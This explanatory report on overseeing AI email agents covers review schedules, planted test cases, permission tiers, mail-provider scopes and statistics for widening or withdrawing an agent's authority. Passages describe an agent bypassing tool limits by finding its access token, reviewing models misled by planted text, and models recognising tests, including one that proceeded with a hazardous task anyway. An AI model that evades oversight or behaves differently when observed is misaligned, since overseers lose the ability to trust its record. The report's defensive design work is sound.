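Reviewers probably miss more in long sessions. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* cites earlier research finding that attention can decline within ten minutes on a simple monitoring task. This is another reason to review four messages a day rather than 20 on Friday. But short sessions won't remove the problem, because people miss the rarer of two targets even when the other appears often enough to keep them alert.

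People may also check less as they get used to a system. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people at a Milan university to judge seven AI answers about videos. After each answer, they said whether they would reject the AI's help on a similar task, use it but check the result, or delegate the task completely. The odds of choosing a higher level of delegation rose by about 22% with each task, even after the researchers adjusted for how much participants trusted the system.

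Participants only stated an intention, and many saw the videos in the same order, so differences between the videos may account for part of the rise. The rise is still a reason to schedule reviews instead of waiting until the user feels one is due.

### Planted test cases

Real threats are rare in luggage, and airports deal with this partly by showing screeners fake ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that projects images of bombs, guns and knives onto X-rays of real luggage, which gives screeners regular feedback and lets employers measure their performance. Screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must attend remedial training.

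In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one in ten of the 250 real displays contained a T. Students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 test displays with feedback, and false alarms stayed rare.

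When students had to look for both a T and an O, planted targets helped them mainly with the letter the researchers had planted more often. So test emails with a wrong recipient might make a reviewer better at noticing wrong recipients but do little to help them notice a promise the agent had no authority to make. The tests should cover every kind of mistake the employer cares about.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. Becker and colleagues found mixed evidence that having two readers reduces the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also increased false alarms. In a mail review, most false alarms would waste only a few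 minutes, unless the reviewer sends a client a needless correction.

The calculation above assumed that the reviewer recognises half of the bad messages she reads. An employer could also use planted cases to measure this rate by mixing them into the sample. At the rate in Becker's experiment, 20 real messages would come with four planted ones. If she caught six of twelve over three weeks, her true rate could still be anywhere from about 20% to 80%, so the employer would need months of tests or results from several reviewers. The software should put the tests in the review queue but keep them out of the audit trail, which has to remain a record of what happened.

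A reviewer who misses a planted error may be tired. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose responding with a break, a change of reviewer or retraining. Changing the reviewer suits the weekly sample, where a newcomer might question something that everyone else has stopped noticing, but not the daily digest, because nobody else knows the user's plans as well as she does.

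### Letting another model read the log

A model can read all 200 messages and pass the suspicious ones to a person. If it flagged 80% of the bad messages and 2% of the good ones, it would flag five or six messages in an average week, and nearly 30% of those would be bad, compared with 1% of a random sample. If the person still recognised only half of the bad messages she read, she would find at least one in 64% of weeks, compared with 10% when she reads 20 messages at random.

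That 64% holds only if the model misses each bad message independently. A reviewing model trained similarly to the agent may misread an ambiguous request in the same way, and planted text in the log may mislead it too. The model could then miss the same kind of mistake every week, and the person would never see it.

An organisation can reduce this risk by choosing a reviewing model from a different maker and hiding the agent's explanations from it. It should also have a person read some of the messages the model passed, though this check is slow. If the model misses both bad messages, a person who reads five of those it passed has only about a 5% chance of seeing either, so complaints remain important.

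An agent's average accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At those rates, they would review about 78 of every 200 messages for the first system and 59 for the second. Most employers would want far better than 76% reliability for mail to clients.

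If flagged messages arrive faster than people read them, some will go unread even though a review is scheduled. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends monitoring the length of the approval queue, and the queue of log entries awaiting review needs the same monitoring.

### Who should review, and is it worth the time?

The user should read the daily digest because she knows what she asked for, but she is a poor choice as the only reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users have to oversee the agent while pursuing their own goals. She may also not want to report a mistake she approved herself.

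Her manager could read the weekly sample and compare agents across the team, but a trained colleague outside her line of management may be a better choice because the mailbox may hold messages to a doctor, a union or the personnel department. The administrator should handle the alerts and the access review, since both concern settings that the user may not be able to see or change. For someone who works alone, the software could add a few risky entries and a few randomly chosen ones to the digest.

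The table gives a rough weekly budget for one agent. The times are assumptions, which an employer should replace with its own.

| Review | Who does it | Minutes a week |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Administrator | 10 |
| Daily digest, 3 minutes a day | User | 15 |
| Weekly sample, 20 messages at a minute each | Manager or trained colleague | 20 |
| Access review, 30 minutes a quarter | Administrator | 2 |
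| Total | | 47 |

If the agent saves two minutes on each of its 200 weekly messages, it saves 400 minutes a week. The review schedule in the table uses about 12% of that time, and reading every message would use half. If the agent mostly handles short replies and saves 30 seconds on each, it saves only 100 minutes a week, and the same schedule uses nearly half. Approval prompts reduce the savings further.

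The time it takes to find a mistake depends more on which messages a reviewer reads than on how many. If she needs a minute per message and recognises half of the bad ones, reading random messages takes an average of 200 minutes per mistake found. If one of the two bad messages is among the 30 risky ones, reading only the risky group takes about 60 minutes per mistake found. Using the reviewing model described above reduces this to about seven minutes, but she never sees the mistakes the model misses.

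Whether it's worth an hour of reading to catch one mistake depends on how serious the mistake is. It's probably worth it for a contract sent to the wrong client, but not for a clumsy reply to a colleague. If an employer can't review the messages that matter, it can let the agent draft them and have a person send them.

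## How are an agent's permissions divided into tiers?

An agent that may draft client mail but must leave the sending to a person is in a capability tier. Most of what an agent does with mail and meetings fits into five tiers. The table below is an example that an employer would adapt to its own work. Each tier adds to the powers in the rows above it.

| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does | Worst plausible error |
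|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Search and summarise mail, read calendars | Reads the summaries and acts on them herself | The summary leaves out a deadline |
| Label and draft | Label and archive mail, write drafts, block out time on the user's own calendar | Edits and sends every draft | A client's complaint sits unread in an archive folder |
| Send after approval | Send mail, invite people and move meetings once a person accepts | Reads each prompt and decides | She approves a contract addressed to the wrong Dana |
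| Send alone within limits | Do the same without asking, for listed recipients and topics, up to a daily number | Sets the limits, answers prompts for everything else, reads the daily digest | Every client on the list gets a wrong meeting time |
| Standing authority | Run the mailbox and calendar without asking, apart from a few reserved actions | Reads alerts and a weekly sample | The agent sends out a confidential file, and nobody notices for days |

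An agent with read-only access can still leak what it reads, as the EchoLeak flaw showed. A read-only tier should therefore also withhold web links and any other tool that can send text out of the mailbox.

In a shared mailbox, a colleague may send an agent's draft because it looks finished, so the software should mark the drafts that an agent wrote.

Limits work best when they are narrow. The account manager might let her agent confirm meeting times with twenty named clients, but email no more than ten recipients a day and send no attachments. If the agent gets a time zone wrong, at most ten clients hear the wrong time before she reads that evening's digest. The software should count recipients instead of messages, because one email to a mailing list can reach 300 people. It should also check the CC and BCC fields and look up who belongs to a group address.

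Fixed rules can check the recipients and the number of messages. A limit on topics is weaker, because a model has to judge whether a message is only about scheduling. Cheng and colleagues propose a similar split, with fixed rules for explicitly restricted actions and a language model for ambiguous ones. For routine messages, an employer can avoid relying on a model's judgment by using a template. Software fills in the meeting time from the calendar, and the agent can't add any text.

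Even when an agent has standing authority, a person should keep some actions for herself, such as accepting contract terms, permanently deleting mail and setting up automatic forwarding. The agent should never be able to change its own limits.

### Grading automation before AI agents

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation for people who operate undersea equipment remotely. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces later scales, including the one for self-driving cars, back to this work.

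VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* quotes three levels from a ten-level scale of this kind. At level 3, the computer narrows the options to a few and the person picks one. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out, as with the cancel button on a delayed email. At level 9, the computer informs the person only if it decides to. No tier for an email agent should work like level 9, because the person could review only what the agent chose to report.

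In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided automated work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They argued that each part can have its own level of automation. An email agent might sort a whole inbox unaided but need approval for every reply, a difference that a single level for the whole agent would hide.

### Maes's two thresholds

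*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes an email agent and a calendar agent that learned by watching their user. Each time she handled a message or an invitation, the agent stored the details and what she did. When a new message or invitation arrived, the agent looked up the most similar earlier cases, for example the closest five, and predicted she would do the same again.

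The agent also calculated its confidence in each prediction:

`confidence = (1 − (d_same / n_same) / (d_other / n_other)) × n_total / N`

`N` is the number of earlier cases the agent consults, and `n_total` is how many of them are similar enough to count. Of those, `n_same` ended in the predicted action and `n_other` ended in a different one. `d_same` and `d_other` are the distances to the closest case in each group, and a smaller distance means the cases are more alike.

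Suppose the user filed four of the five closest messages under "Invoices" and answered the fifth. The closest filed message is at distance 0.2 and the answered one at 0.6. The agent's confidence that she will file the new message is

`(1 − (0.2/4) / (0.6/1)) × 5/5 ≈ 0.92`

If she had filed only three of the five, with distances of 0.3 and 0.4, the confidence would be 0.5.

The user set two confidence thresholds for each kind of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold the agent suggested the action, and above the higher "do-it" threshold it acted without asking. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9, it would suggest filing a message when its confidence was between the two and file the message itself when its confidence was above 0.9. Maes and Kozierok advised setting a higher "do-it" threshold for actions that are harder to reverse. The user could also ask for a report of everything the agent had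 done on its own and tell it not to do something again.

Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar agents on several months' worth of meeting problems. The agents eventually made mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. But the users were simulated, and tests with real people had only just begun. The researchers expected real users' inconsistency to slow the learning.

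This kind of confidence measures how closely a new case resembles past ones. It works reasonably well for filing newsletters but is a poor guide to whether an action is authorised, because a forged invoice may look very much like the real ones.

Maes and Kozierok also argued early on for starting an agent with little independence. They thought a fully capable agent would make the user feel she had lost control, while one that improves gradually would give her time to learn how it makes decisions. In a 1994 article, Maes described trust as whether the user feels comfortable delegating, according to lecture notes in Brandeis University's *Agents*. A user can feel comfortable with an unreliable agent, so an employer needs evidence beyond the user's comfort before widening the agent's permissions.

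### When should an assistant act, ask or stay silent?

Maes and Kozierok let the user choose the thresholds. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), showed how to calculate a threshold from how harmful a mistake would be. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that helped people make appointments from their email.

When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability *p* that she wanted to schedule something. The estimate came from a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then filled in an appointment, asked whether she wanted help, or did nothing.

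Horvitz gives each outcome a value *u*, depending on whether the assistant acts and whether the user wanted it to. The expected values of acting and of doing nothing are

`act:     p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)`

`nothing: p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)`

The threshold is the probability at which these are equal. Let the *gain* be how much better off the user is when the assistant does something she wanted, and the *cost* how much worse off she is when it does something she didn't want, each compared with doing nothing. Solving for *p* gives

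`p* = cost / (cost + gain)`

If a wrong act does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should act alone only when it is more than 99% sure the act is right. If a wrong act does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%. An unwanted email to a client might be close to the first case, and an unnecessary entry in the user's own calendar close to the second.

Those thresholds apply when the only alternative to acting is doing nothing. Horvitz adds the option of asking the user, which creates two thresholds, one for asking and a higher one for acting alone. Suppose a right act saves the user one minute, a wrong one wastes four, and answering a question takes a tenth of a minute. Asking is then better than doing nothing once *p* passes 10%, and acting alone is better than asking only above 97.5%. An assistant that can ask quickly should therefore act alone much less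 often than the 80% threshold suggests.

This assumes that the user always answers correctly, which Yan's experiment gives reason to doubt. If she mistakenly accepts half of the actions she doesn't want, she loses an average of 2.1 minutes each time the assistant asks about one (a tenth of a minute to answer, plus half of the four minutes she loses when an unwanted action goes ahead). Asking is then the best choice only when *p* is between 70% and 95%. Below 70%, she is better off if the assistant doesn't propose the action.

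Horvitz's *p* is also just the chance that the user wants the help. The account manager's agent could be 99% sure that she wants a client meeting moved and still move the wrong one. That mattered less with LookOut, because a wrong guess produced an appointment form that the user could correct or close. For an agent that sends messages, *p* has to be the chance that the user wants this exact message sent to this exact person.

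LookOut also did less when it was unsure. If it couldn't identify a day and time in the message, it only opened the calendar at the most relevant week. Similarly, an email agent that can't tell which meeting its user means could prepare a draft for each and let her choose.

LookOut withdrew its question if the user was too busy to answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, a later paper on sharing decisions between people and software, notes that Horvitz's method doesn't account for a late or missing answer. The method would need changes wherever waiting is harmful. For example, leaving a prompt about Thursday's meeting unanswered becomes more harmful as Thursday approaches. The software could pass the prompt to a colleague the user has named, which would avoid a missed deadline and an unapproved message.

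A method that only weighs benefits against drawbacks would allow an action the principal had forbidden if the benefit were large enough. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore requires authorization no matter how large the benefit is. If the agent doesn't know whether it has authority for an outside action, it may ask but may not act. The framework also sets a maximum probability of severe loss. An employer can combine the two approaches by using the tier to set what the agent may do and a confidence threshold to decide when it should do it.

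### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An *operator* directs the work, and the agent helps on request. A *collaborator* shares the planning and work with the agent and can take over at any time. A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential. An *observer* can read the activity logs, and their only control is an emergency off-switch.

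The tier in which the agent sends after approval is close to the approver level. The standing-authority tier does not reach the observer level, because the user can still correct the agent and change its rules. Feng and colleagues see a case for observer-level agents in closed test environments or where people's involvement would make the result worse, but an ordinary mailbox meets neither condition.

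Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. For example, developers can make a highly capable agent ask before every action or let a weak one work alone on a simple task. So a better model doesn't by itself justify a higher permission tier. Feng and colleagues leave open how to stop approvers from accepting requests without checking them.

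They also separate autonomy from *agency*, which depends largely on the agent's tools. The email ladder combines the two. Moving from reading to drafting gives the agent new tools, while moving from approved sending to limited sending removes a person from a step. Combining them makes the ladder simple to explain, but the ladder can't describe every arrangement. For example, an agent that summarises the inbox every morning while its user sleeps has very limited tools but a lot of autonomy.

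### Why one setting for the whole agent is too coarse

MultiMail sells mailboxes for AI agents. Its *Graduated Oversight for AI Email Agents* lists five oversight modes, from read-only to autonomous, including one in which the agent needs approval even to read a message. The customer picks a mode for each mailbox, and MultiMail's servers enforce it. A customer who wants different rules for different recipients or subjects has to create separate mailboxes.

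Setting one permission mode for each email address can work for a company with one address for billing and another for support. It doesn't suit an account manager who receives lunch invitations and contract disputes at the same address. She would have to either approve every reply to a lunch invitation or let the agent answer disputes without her approval.

It makes more sense to assign a tier to each kind of action, based on whether anyone can undo it, who will see it, and how sensitive it is. Each of these factors limits how high a tier the action can have, and the strictest limit applies. In the examples below, a message that nobody can recall never goes above the limited sending tier, and a message to a new outside address always needs approval.

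| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Who sees it? | How sensitive is it? | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label a newsletter | Yes | Only the user | Low | Standing authority |
| Accept a team meeting | Yes | Colleagues | Low | Standing authority |
| Confirm a time with a regular client | No | A known outsider | Low | Send alone within limits |
| Send a colleague the salary list | No | A colleague | High | Send after approval |
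| Send a brochure to a new address | No | An unknown outsider | Low | Send after approval |
| Answer a client who threatens to sue | No | A known outsider | Very high | Label and draft |

Averaging the three answers would be a mistake, because a safe audience would then make up for sensitive content. MultiMail's sample code shows the risk of checking only the audience. It automatically approves any message to the company's own domain, so an email with Mac's bank balances would have gone to his colleagues without review.

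The software also has to classify everything that leaves the mailbox, including quoted text. A reply that says "Ten o'clock works" is harmless by itself, but the thread quoted beneath it may contain prices meant for a different client.

### A public body that dropped its approval step

Whether an email counts as reversible can depend on who receives it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes an agent at a public-sector organisation that receives a steady stream of PDFs, emails and receipts. The agent works out which unit should handle each item, writes a summary and emails the item to that unit.

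In one version of the design, an expert had to approve every dispatch after seeing the proposed unit, the summary and a written justification. As the classifier that chose the unit became more accurate, the designers expected too few misdirected items to justify approving every dispatch, so they left the approval step out of the working system. The agent now sends an item without approval when the classifier's confidence is high enough and passes the rest to an expert. This confidence threshold is much like Maes and Kozierok's "do-it" threshold.

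Safin and Balta rate actions on a five-level scale of agency, where level 4 covers changes that are easy to undo and level 5 covers changes that are hard to undo. They put the dispatch emails at level 4 because recipients can correct errors. For the same reason, they decided against holding each email as a draft first. They say a draft stage would have been justified if the agent had written directly to an official case record.

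That reasoning is sound for a stray receipt, which the wrong unit can forward. It is weaker for a letter with someone's medical details, because the wrong person has already read it by the time it is forwarded. It fails for most mail to outsiders, who have no duty to report a mistake and may benefit from it.

The case shows that an organisation can stop approving every item and approve only doubtful ones, but it doesn't show how well this works. Safin and Balta don't report the confidence cut-off, or the error rate before or after the change. A cut-off also can't catch an item that the classifier confidently sends to the wrong place. The organisation could estimate the number of such errors by counting the items that units send back, although it would miss misdirected items that recipients ignore.

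### Where technical permissions don't match the tiers

Mail providers divide access differently from these tiers, using *scopes*, which are named permissions that a user or administrator grants when connecting an app. An employer may believe it has limited an agent to one tier when the scope it granted covers a higher one.

Gmail has no scope that matches the label-and-draft tier. The scope for drafting, `gmail.compose`, also permits sending, as does `gmail.modify`, the broader scope required to apply labels to messages.

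Microsoft Graph, the interface apps use to access Microsoft 365, has separate permissions for drafting and sending email. An app with `Mail.ReadWrite` can create and edit drafts but needs `Mail.Send` to send them. However, `Mail.ReadWrite` also lets the app delete messages, so an agent meant only to label and draft email could still empty a folder.

An agent that can't send email may still be able to send text to strangers through calendar invitations. In Microsoft 365, an app with `Calendars.ReadWrite` can create an event with attendees, and Outlook then sends them invitations, even if the app has no permission to send mail. In Google Calendar, the app's request includes a setting that controls whether guests receive email notifications. Neither service's calendar write scope distinguishes colleagues from outsiders, and an invitation's description can be several paragraphs long.

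None of these scopes can require approval before sending or restrict recipients to a list of twenty clients, so the software between the model and the mail service has to enforce those limits. Safin and Balta call one way of doing this *tool fencing*, in which the tool rejects any request outside set bounds, whatever the model outputs. A fenced calendar tool could reject any event with an outside attendee unless a person had approved it. In the dispatch system, fencing blocked the agent from making changes to the document system that its task didn't require.

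For an agent that should only draft in Gmail, the software can hold the broad scope but not give the model a tool for sending. This works only if the agent can't get the access token, the digital key the software presents to Gmail. An agent that can run its own code on the same machine might find the token and contact Gmail directly, so the software should keep it on a system the agent can't reach.

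Providers sometimes change what a scope covers, so an administrator should test the limits before relying on them. She can connect the agent to a dummy account, tell it to send an email and invite an outside address to a meeting, and check whether either message arrives.

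## When has an agent earned more permission, and when should it lose some?

The account manager chose "Always allow" after twenty successful reschedulings. But an agent that gets one rescheduling in seven wrong has almost a 5% chance of completing twenty without a mistake, so twenty successes rule out only a very bad agent. To give an agent more permission based on its record, an employer needs a much longer record and some reason to think that the work at the next tier will resemble the work already done.

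### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent sends *n* messages, someone checks them all, and none is wrong. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and each message is an independent trial, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

`(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n`

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have yet to see a complication, provided *n* is above 30. For an agent that sends 40 messages a day, it gives these figures:

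| Failure rate to rule out | Clean sends needed | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 75 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 750 |

So it takes 75 working days to show that an agent picks the wrong recipient less than once in 1,000 sends. An agent can still pass by luck, since about five out of 100 agents with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would finish this trial without a mistake.

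The rule counts only messages that somebody checked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, guidance for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If a reviewer notices half of the wrong messages she reads, the employer needs 6,000 clean sends instead of 3,000. If she reads a sample of 20 a week, she will need almost three years to read 3,000.

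### Deciding before the trial ends

An employer that restarts its count of error-free sends after every error will eventually give more permission to almost any agent. An agent that fails once in 1,000 sends needs about 19,000 sends, on average, to complete 3,000 in a row without an error.

*Sequential testing*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, replaces the restarts with a running score. Suppose the employer wants to promote agents that fail once in 5,000 sends and reject those that fail once in 1,000, with about a 5% chance of each kind of mistake. The score starts at zero. Each clean send adds one point, and each failure subtracts

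`ln 5 / (0.001 − 0.0002) ≈ 2,010`

points, where 5 is how many times more likely a failure is with the bad agent than with the good one. The employer promotes the agent when the score reaches

`ln 19 / (0.001 − 0.0002) ≈ 3,680`

and rejects it at −3,680. The 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%.

An agent that makes no mistakes passes the test after 3,680 sends, or 92 working days. One mistake delays the pass to about 5,690 sends. An agent that makes two mistakes in its first 340 sends fails the test within nine days. On average, a good agent needs between 5,000 and 6,000 sends, while a fixed-length test with similar error rates needs about 9,150.

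Even with sequential testing, an agent that makes no mistakes can't earn promotion in much fewer than 3,000 sends at this standard, because a bad agent could too easily get through a shorter run without a mistake by luck. Sequential testing saves time by rejecting bad agents early and letting good ones recover from a single mistake.

### Counting harm as well as errors

An agent with a lower error rate can do more harm. One agent might misspell a colleague's name in ten messages out of 1,000, while another sends one contract in 1,000 messages to the wrong client. If a misspelling takes a minute to fix and a misdirected contract takes two working days, the second agent does nearly 100 times as much harm.

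An employer therefore needs a separate limit on mistakes for each level of severity. The employer should also count serious mistakes that an approval prompt stopped, since the prompt won't be there once the agent has more permission.

No realistic track record is long enough to show that an agent's worst mistakes are rare enough. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 emails sent without such a mistake, or 30 years at 40 emails per working day. The employer has to prevent those mistakes by withholding permission for the action or limiting its effects.

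### When many actions count as one

Messages in the same thread often succeed or fail together. An agent that mistakes one Dana for another in its first reply will probably repeat the mistake in the next nineteen. Suppose 3,000 sends came from 150 threads of 20 messages each, and the messages in each thread either all succeeded or all failed. The employer would then have only 150 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 2% of threads rather than 0.1% of messages.

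An agent may also have a long clean record because it never met the conditions in which it fails, as probably happened with Yue's toy inbox. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes this problem in software testing, where a faulty method of choosing tests can systematically miss the inputs that cause failures. More tests of the same kind don't help, so the assessor needs other evidence that the tests aren't missing those inputs.

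Breaking the agent's record down by situation can reveal gaps in the evidence. If only 30 of the 3,000 messages involved two people with the same first name, the upper limit on the error rate for that situation is about 10%, even if the overall record looks good. The employer can fill such gaps with staged cases in a test mailbox.

### When the next tier brings different work

Giving an agent more permission changes what it has to do. A user who expects to check every draft may give a vague instruction and fix the result. Once she stops checking every draft, the agent has to handle the same instruction without her corrections. She may also start giving it harder messages because it did well on easy ones.

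An agent's average score can stay high on new work even when one part of its performance is weak. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) tested a system from their company, Pheo, on 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with an AI model as the judge. When the requests moved to a new topic, the average quality score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear next step was 0.770. An email agent could likewise stay polite while its replies became less useful.

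An employer can reduce the uncertainty by running a shadow trial before moving the agent to the next permission tier. The software marks each message the agent could have sent without approval at that tier, but still asks the user to approve it. This tests the agent on the decisions it would make after promotion, although the user still knows that she will see each message.

### How much of the record survives an update?

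Rail engineers also have to decide how much a product's past service counts after a change. According to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015), the standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation for the two highest safety levels, with at least two years' experience on different equipment and detailed records of even minor changes.

Statisticians can combine old information with a new record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for doing this when nobody has yet seen a failure, because ignoring the old information discards useful knowledge. If an employer judged that an agent's old record was worth 1,000 clean sends with the new version, that version would need only 2,000 more to reach 3,000.

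An agent's past record can mislead after its model changes. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) explains that when engineers have more data on an old system, their reliability estimate adjusts more slowly to a changed one. Suppose an agent sends 3,000 emails without a mistake, then switches to a new model that makes two mistakes in its first 200. The combined record shows one failure in 1,600 emails, but the new model is failing once in 100. The paper recommends asking experts how much the change is likely to affect reliability, instead of adding the records together.

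For email agents, a cautious starting point would be:

| Change | What still counts from the old record | What to do before restoring the permission |
|---|---|---|
| New model | No clean sends | Replay saved cases, then run a new trial |
| New standing instructions | Clean sends of kinds the change doesn't affect, if a replay gives the same results | Replay saved cases, and run a new trial for the affected kinds |
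| New connector | The record on wrong recipients, but not on leaked information | Test what the agent could now disclose, and to whom |

Past failures should be kept as test cases and rerun after every update. *Soei* (2026) proposes replaying saved tasks for coding agents and automatically demoting an agent if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. If an agent completes 300 varied cases without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1% for similar work, but the replay can't reveal new kinds of failure.

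If the maker replaces the model every two months, an agent that sends 40 messages a day will never finish a 75-day trial. An employer can solve this by combining the records of all users who have the same version and settings. With 100 users, the combined record would cover 4,000 messages a day and reveal common faults much faster, but it could still miss a fault that occurs only in one person's mailbox.

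### Edits and approvals as evidence

A user's edit to a draft is evidence of an error if it corrects a fact, a time or a recipient, but a change of tone may only reflect taste. An approval the user clicked without reading is not evidence of how well the agent performed.

If email users noticed only 13.6% of serious mistakes, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands, an employer would need about 22,000 clean approvals, not 3,000, to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The employer therefore has to measure how often its own users catch mistakes before it counts their approvals as evidence.

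Weber and Taneja base promotion on the share of an agent's outputs that a person corrects. The software calculates this share for each skill over successive batches. The agent moves up only if the share is below a set limit and lower than it was three batches earlier, and a person authorises the change. If the system also scores quality automatically and reliably, enough outputs must pass that check too. As written, the rule would hold back an agent that had never needed a correction, because its correction rate couldn't fall any further.

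Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend occasionally planting errors to find out. Their pilot measured answer quality and did not test the promotion rule.

### Does the agent behave differently when someone is checking?

A trial could also mislead an employer if the agent recognised it as a trial and behaved better than usual. Current models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best.

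Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests when asked. Evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which it wrote that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. But the study found no systematic effect of such suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and went ahead with the hazardous task anyway.

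The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

An agent's real work is therefore better evidence for a promotion than its work in a test mailbox, but the agent is also being observed when it has to ask for approval. The software can give the agent the same response whether a person or a standing rule allowed a message, which makes it harder for the agent to tell when a person is checking. Reviewers should also compare a random sample of messages from before and after the promotion, and the agent should not be able to know which ones they will read.

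### Rules proposed in 2026

**Losing authority faster than regaining it.** Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested a rule called TRAP. It calculates a readiness score from estimates of trust, stability and risk, each between 0 and 1:

`score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk`

The score falls into one of six bands, each with its own level of authority. To move up one level, an agent needs three consecutive readings at least 0.05 above the top of its current band. If the score drops by more than 0.10 between two readings, the agent immediately falls to the level that matches its new score.

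For example, an agent with trust of 0.8, stability of 0.8 and risk of 0.2 scores 0.60, which is in the band for level 3. If trust suddenly falls to 0.5, the score drops to 0.45 and the agent moves down to level 2. If trust instead falls by 0.05 at each of six readings, the score drops by only 0.025 at a time, and the agent stays at level 3 even though its score also ends at 0.45.

Shihab and colleagues ran 100 simulated sequences of readings to compare TRAP with a symmetric rule, which required three consecutive readings to raise or lower an agent's authority. After a sudden decline, TRAP cut authority at once, while the symmetric rule took two more readings. TRAP also began restoring authority sooner once conditions improved, after about 11 readings instead of 17. But when the same decline was spread over 20 readings, TRAP left the agent with more authority than its score justified for 16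 to 19 of them, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule.

A gradual decline is quite likely in email, for instance as an agent's saved notes about clients go out of date. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger that fires whenever the score is low, however slowly it fell, but they haven't tested it. Their experiment used no AI agent, and its levels granted no actual permissions.

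*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes software that reduces an agent's permissions when the evidence supporting them no longer applies to the present situation, even if that evidence is still valid. For example, a clean record with last month's model is still accurate, but it may not apply to this month's model. The software works out which permissions depended on that evidence and reduces only those. It never raises permissions above the ceiling set by the principal.

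Each change in authority gets a new number, and the software rejects any action it authorised under an earlier number. This would be useful for delayed email. If the account manager's agent queued a message at 9:00 and its model changed at 9:05, the software would stop the message and check it again under the new permissions.

Shajari tested a prototype with scripted cases in which an agent traded shares through a simulated broker. When market conditions moved outside those covered by the evidence, the agent's authority fell from placing live orders of up to $10,000 to proposing practice orders of up to $1,000. It regained its authority when conditions returned to normal. Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, but changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. The prototype rejected an outdated order before it reached the broker.

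The software followed its rules in the test cases Shajari wrote. The tests don't show whether it would notice a change nobody had listed as relevant, and they didn't include gradual promotion from a low level.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, recommends at least three work cycles before a system's first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third, with no critical errors during the assessment. Any team member can demote the system without formal approval, and demotion is immediate if the team no longer has enough people to check the system's work. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for network operations, treats repeated human overrides as grounds for a review and possible demotion.

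Written rules for demoting an agent also help when people overreact. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, that people can quickly lose trust in automation after an unexpected error. Without a written rule, a user might demote an agent over an embarrassing typo but overlook a gradual increase in wrong meeting times.

### A sample rule for internal replies

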